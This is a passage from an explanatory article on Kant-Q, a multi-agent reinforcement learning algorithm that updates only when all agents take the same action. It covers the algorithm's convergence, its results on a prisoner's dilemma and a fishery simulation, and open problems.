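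So this reply needs both a fact about the population and a disputed principle of rationality. Under causal decision theory, players count only what their choice causes, so they would confess even against a twin. A correlation as high as 71% seems unlikely among people, at least among strangers. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that the premise can be literally true for AI agents, because they may share source code.

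### An algorithm that learns only when everybody matches

In November 2026, Bharadwaj and colleagues turned the Kantian question into a learning algorithm, Kant-Q. It is for symmetric games that unfold over time, in which all agents observe the same state but don't know the rules. Each agent keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates how well it would do if all agents took action a in state s and then continued in the best common way. After each step, it learns its own reward, the next state and one bit indicating whether all agents took the same action. If they did, the agent makes the usual Q-learning update to the entry for that state and action; otherwise, it leaves the table unchanged.

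Ordinary Q-learning has trouble with several agents because each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, and the others keep changing their behavior. Kant-Q avoids this by updating its table only on steps where every agent has taken the same action. On those steps, the reward and the next state have the same probabilities as in a decision problem where a single agent chooses for everybody. The other agents therefore affect how often Kant-Q updates the table, but not the values the table converges to.

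This makes the proof fairly easy, since standard results on single-agent Q-learning apply. If every entry is updated often enough and the learning rates shrink suitably, all the agents' tables converge to the same limit with probability 1. The best actions in that limit form a simple Kantian equilibrium among policies that don't randomise. If each state has only one best action, all agents agree on it after some finite time.

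Bharadwaj and colleagues first tested Kant-Q on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two agents. The Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate and received 3 per round, while agents trained separately with ordinary Q-learning learned to always defect and received 1. Agents trained on the average reward of both players also learned to cooperate.

The harder test was a fishery with up to 200 agents. A full lake holds 20 tons per agent, and each month every agent asks for one of eight amounts between 0 and 50 tons. Whatever remains doubles, up to the lake's capacity, so the best common policy is to take 10 tons each, every month. The trained agents then fished for up to 12 months:

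| Method | Catch per agent, 5 agents | Months survived | Catch per agent, 200 agents | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 120 tons | 12 | 120 tons | 12 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 50 tons | 5.4 | 20 tons | 1 |
| Independent Q-learning | 20 tons | 1 | 20 tons | 1 |
| Q-learning on the team's average reward, 10% exploration | 113 tons | 12 | 20 tons | 1 |

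The five agents trained on the team's reward came close in total, but some of them caught much more than others.

The first two rows differ in how the agents explore. In independent exploration, each agent picks one of eight actions at random half the time. Five agents will then all try a given action that none of them currently prefers about once in a million visits, and training lasted a million steps. With 200 agents this practically never happens. In shared exploration, the agents agree on a random seed before they start, so they all try the same action at every step and every step produces an update. The time needed then hardly depends on the number of agents. Kantian reasoning was supposed to make agreement unnecessary, but here the agents still need a small agreement about how to learn. In an infinite population, learning would not work without it.

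Kant-Q as it stands also can't solve the two-road game, because the best policy there is to randomise and its table has no entry for randomised choices. Adding "take B with probability 1/2" as an action would presumably fix this.

The restriction to a shared state is more serious for mean field games. In the epidemic, the best policy may tell healthy people to distance and infected people to socialise, so agents who follow the same policy take different actions and the bit stays at 0. Bharadwaj and colleagues say the main open problem is learning about common policies instead of common actions. In asymmetric games, the question of which common action is best may not even have a shared answer, since agents may have different actions available or may disagree about which is best. Roemer's multiplicative and additive versions might help in these games, but they need continuous actions, and nobody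 has yet built them into Kant-Q.

The algorithm relies on every agent using it. If one agent always defects, the others never see a step on which everybody cooperated, so their estimate for cooperation stays at its random initial value. They neither detect nor punish the defector. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having agents test whether the others are Kantian and play a best response if they are not.
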